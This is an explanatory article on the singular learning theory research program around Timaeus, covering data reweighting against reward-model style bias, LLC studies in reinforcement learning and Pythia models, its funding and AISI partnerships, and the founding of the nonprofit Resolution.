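Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked backwards from the change they wanted in a network to calculate which training data to emphasize. In a small language model, this made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a bracket task that several algorithms solve perfectly on the training data, they steered the network towards one algorithm by targeting its LLC. These interventions are an advance on the 2024 study of induction heads, which only observed training. But in the language model they changed the data, so that experiment does not show that degeneracy causes the circuit to form.

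In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to earn high scores. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, partly because the preferred answer in open preference data sets is the longer one 56 to 63 percent of the time.

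The researchers trained a reward model in the normal way and sampled parameter settings around it. From these samples they estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on the three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in the easy part and the worse one in the hard part, while both answers have the same style in the normal part. The researchers then calculated a weight for every training pair, aiming to improve performance on the hard part and worsen it on the easy part, and retrained the model.

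Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on the hard part and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on the easy part. The gap, which reflects the influence of style, shrank from 45 points to 17. On pairs with matching style, accuracy slipped from 70.6 to 69.1 percent, so the new model was less biased but no better at judging content. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main score, so a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, is the fairer check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and they helped somewhat in a Llama model. This suggests that they capture something about the data as well as about one network.

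The calculation uses covariances over sampled parameter settings and does not need the λ·log n term. Its success therefore supports the program's sampling tools more than it supports Watanabe's formula. Vaintrob had argued the same about the earlier results with susceptibilities.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train current AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Watanabe's theorems concern prediction, so they do not cover this case directly. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to it. They replaced the loss with the regret G, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward that the agent earns:

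F ≈ n·G(w*) + λ·log n

Here n is the number of recorded attempts at the task. The proof assumes that no attempt can do better than the best expected result from its starting point. This holds, for example, when every move has a predictable outcome and the network can represent an optimal strategy.

They tested the theory on a simplified version of a task that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had described in 2025. An agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid towards a piece of cheese, which appears more often in the top-left corner than elsewhere. The task has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. In one run, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose, as in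 the opposing staircases of the toy model.

The rise in the LLC is weak evidence for SLT here too. But in every run, the LLC estimate also fell slowly during the last phase, while the agent's behaviour barely changed. The small transformers had shown similar falls. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relation between their posterior and gradient descent an open challenge.

The program's next step seems to be reinforcement learning in language models. As of July 2026, the latest models Timaeus had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face came from reinforcement-learning runs on language models with 410 million and one billion parameters, judging by their file names.

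### The studies from 2023 to 2026

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the LLC with how far a language model can be compressed. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) applied susceptibilities to simple abstract computers instead of neural networks. The table gives the year each study first appeared.

| Year | Study | Problem | Who defined it | What the researchers measured | Did it answer a question from Anthropic? |
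|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chen and colleagues | toy model of superposition | Anthropic | posterior, loss and λ | partly, on the jumps in training |
| 2023 | Lau and colleagues | deep linear networks, image classifiers | mathematicians; standard benchmarks | accuracy and behaviour of the LLC estimate | no |
| 2024 | Hoogland and colleagues | small language model; regression | Anthropic; Garg and colleagues | LLC during training | partly, on how the induction circuit forms |
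| 2024 | Wang, Hoogland and colleagues | heads of the same language model | Anthropic; the program | LLC of single heads | no |
| 2025 | Carroll and colleagues | regression with a fixed list of tasks | Raventós and colleagues | LLC and loss | no |
| 2025 | *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* | list sorting | researchers outside Anthropic | LLC and structure during training | no |
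| 2025 | Baker and colleagues | the small language model's response to new data | the program, with the induction circuit as a check | susceptibilities | no |
| 2025 | Urdshals and colleagues | compression of Pythia models | the program | LLC and compressibility | no |
| 2026 | Gordon and colleagues | groups of similar tokens in Pythia-14M | the program | susceptibilities | no |
| 2026 | Wang and Murfet | induction circuit; bracket task | Anthropic; a synthetic task | effect of reweighted data | no |
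| 2026 | Elliott and colleagues | grid with cheese | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | regret and LLC | no |
| 2026 | *Patterning in Practice* | style bias in reward models | the makers of RM-Bench | accuracy after reweighting | no |
| 2026 | Snikkers and colleagues | Turing machines | Murfet and Troiani | susceptibilities | no |

Three of the first four studies used the toy model or induction heads. Only one of the five studies from 2026 did, and it paired the induction circuit with a task from elsewhere. So the research did narrow to these two test cases, but only for about two years.

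The last column points to a different relation between the program and the lab, in which the program borrowed networks and phenomena from Anthropic but mostly asked its own questions about them. Elhage and colleagues had left the jumps in training for others to investigate, and Chen and colleagues did so. Olsson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether induction heads account for in-context learning in large models, and none of the 13 studies tested this.

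### Who uses the methods

The program's papers have appeared at established venues. In 2025, the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS published the paper by Lau and colleagues, the leading machine learning conference ICLR chose the study of single heads as a spotlight paper, and the journal TMLR published the study of the two transformers, more than a year after its preprint. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, accepted *Towards Spectroscopy* and *Patterning* in 2026. Reviewers check whether a paper is sound and new, so acceptance gives the program credibility but does not show that anyone else uses its methods.

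The most thorough outside test comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they asked whether the parts of a network that matter most for a task are also the parts whose weights the task constrains most. They studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, which has public copies from 154 points in training. An algorithm that keeps a stack of open brackets solves the task, so they knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity. They identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on the network, without using any geometry. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs (the layers that process each position separately).

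Changes in a component's causal effect correlated with changes in the trace of its Fisher information, an ordinary measure of curvature. The median partial rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.51, but most of this came from a trend that the whole model shared. The number of constrained directions, a measure closer to λ, gave information about individual components. Across all components, this number followed changes in causal effect, but it did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

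Ji and colleagues also criticize the sampler. With the usual localization strength, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate described a region where the network no longer computes the same thing. With localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior. They solved this by restricting the samples to the region where predictions stay the same, and they compared each estimate with the value that curvature alone would give. They attribute whatever the usual sampler measures beyond curvature to its leaving this region.

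This matters because the LLC's main advantage over the Hessian is that it detects flatness that curvature misses. Ji and colleagues studied only one model on one task, and the model's final accuracy on closing brackets was a moderate 59.5 percent. Still, their result weakens Timaeus's claim to have overcome the main obstacles to estimating the LLC in models with billions of parameters.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training and have not yet used it to predict a transition. Wang and Murfet came closest, because they set out to make the induction circuit form earlier or later, but they already knew that it would form.

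Researchers have also applied the theory to grokking. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) examines how well the free energy predicts when a network will grok, using small networks that researchers can train many times.

### Funding and the UK AI Security Institute

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and a budget of $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year, and was expected to grow to as many as 12 people. The growth came after the first papers on the toy model and the small transformers, but the budget figures do not show which results persuaded the funders.

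Funding and partners also influenced the choice of questions. Timaeus had sought support on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, but did not raise the full amount. Partly because of this, it went straight to the last project in its proposal, which it called singular psychometrics, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The goal was to find out whether SLT can distinguish a model that passes a test by memorizing answers from one that has learned a general method. The same problem had come up on a smaller scale in the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues.

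A second project with AISI concerned the theft of model weights. Thieves can copy a model faster if they can compress it without ruining it. For example, going from 16 to 4 bits per parameter shrinks a model with 6.9 billion parameters from 13.8 gigabytes to about 3.5. A theoretical limit on compression would therefore help estimate the risk. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which takes up the same theme, Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a way to encode data using a model in which the code's extra length depends on the LLC for large amounts of data. In experiments on the Pythia models, LLC estimates tracked how well the models withstood compression, in some cases linearly.

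Neither question came from an AI company. By 2025 the outside partner helping the program choose problems was a government institute. ARIA, a British public research agency, also funded the work on Turing machines.

### Resolution

In June 2026 people from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had been AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four of the seven founders, including Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden, came from Timaeus. The founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a formal verification startup had recently launched as Sequent. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* soon reported that it was approaching 30.

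The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution a grant of $160 million. Resolution said that $108 million of this is certain and that $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The full grant is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but nobody can credit it to SLT alone, still less to the toy model and induction heads, because it backs several lines of research and the grant announcement does not mention SLT. Resolution's launch post listed five areas of interest, including game theory and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors). SLT was one of three subjects under learning theory.

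The launch post describes Timaeus's research as one of the few alignment agendas to have connected pure theory with applications to models with billions of parameters. It also says that researchers might use SLT to find when in training to intervene, but would need other methods to decide which behaviour to aim for.

The founders gave two reasons for not joining an AI company. Their research may show that alignment is very hard, and they think it is easier to raise the alarm from outside. They also believe that safety research at the companies has concentrated on too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that researchers who join with other plans struggle to resist more urgent work. They concede that a company would have given them security, easier access to models, and a better view of how companies train those models.

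Irving gave another reason in an interview with Reed (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. He thinks companies already employ so many safety researchers that one more adds little. In his view, many should move to governments or nonprofits, though it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He also described a disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, from their time at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up, whereas Irving trusts such generalization less. Resolution's central question is likewise whether good behaviour will carry over from situations researchers control to those they don't, which is close to the question Kosoy had wanted SLT to study.

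The companies still influence Resolution despite its independence, since it defines its approach partly by contrast with theirs. They might also regain influence through funding. Resolution's founders expect large new sums for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing, and hope to raise more money from a mix of sources.

Whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind use the LLC is harder to establish, because companies do not publish all their research. The best public indication is Resolution's launch post, in which the founders write that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organization and, in *Import AI 461*, listed learning theory among its research directions, but did not mention SLT or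 the LLC. Neither text rules out private experiments, but together they suggest that the program had not changed practice at the companies by mid-2026.

### What else the program could have studied in 2023

Deep linear networks, which Lau and colleagues used to check the estimator, were the obvious alternative to the toy model but would have been a poor choice for testing a Bayesian transition. With a squared-error loss, every critical point of these networks other than a global minimum is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some direction. Watanabe's formula compares regions around minima, and the toy model has several distinct minima, including the pentagon and the hexagon.

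Murfet had his own test problem. Since 2018, he and his co-authors had been working on Turing machines whose instructions can be uncertain, so that one machine can change smoothly into another and the whole family has a loss landscape. Snikkers and colleagues recently applied susceptibilities to 38,019 simple machines that all correctly identify which strings in a test set contain an A or a 0. Some machines keep accepted and rejected inputs in separate internal states, and others mix the two. The researchers proved that separation leaves a particular pattern in a machine's table of susceptibilities, and their numerical estimates agreed. This tests the tool more strictly than induction heads do, because the researchers know exactly how every machine works.

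Such a study would have had drawbacks in 2023. The group would have had only the LLC, because susceptibilities for neural networks did not yet exist. Interpretability researchers had not studied these machines with other methods, so the group would have had nothing to compare its results with. Critics could also have said that the group had invented a problem to suit its theory, an objection that doesn't apply to Anthropic's problems.

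Some of the best-controlled problems became available only later. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* shows how to calculate λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, and proposes using the values to calibrate samplers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives formulas for the LLC of shallow quadratic networks. Both papers date from 2026, so a group starting in 2023 would have had to do the mathematics first. Modular addition was available, but it came from OpenAI, so using it would have meant replacing one company's problem with another's.

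The closest substitute for induction heads was the in-context regression task of Garg and colleagues. Starting there would have made results only slightly harder to compare, because statisticians know the best possible method for the task. The work would probably have drawn less attention, though, because the alignment researchers the group hoped to interest already knew Anthropic's work on language models.

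Timaeus could also have looked for a new mechanism in the Pythia models, which came out in 2023 with their training checkpoints. Ji and colleagues eventually did this, but they had to establish the bracket circuit by intervention before they could test the LLC against it. Olsson and colleagues had already done that work for induction heads. This saved Timaeus a lot of work at a time when it had four people, $145,000 and an estimator that nobody had yet tried on a language model.
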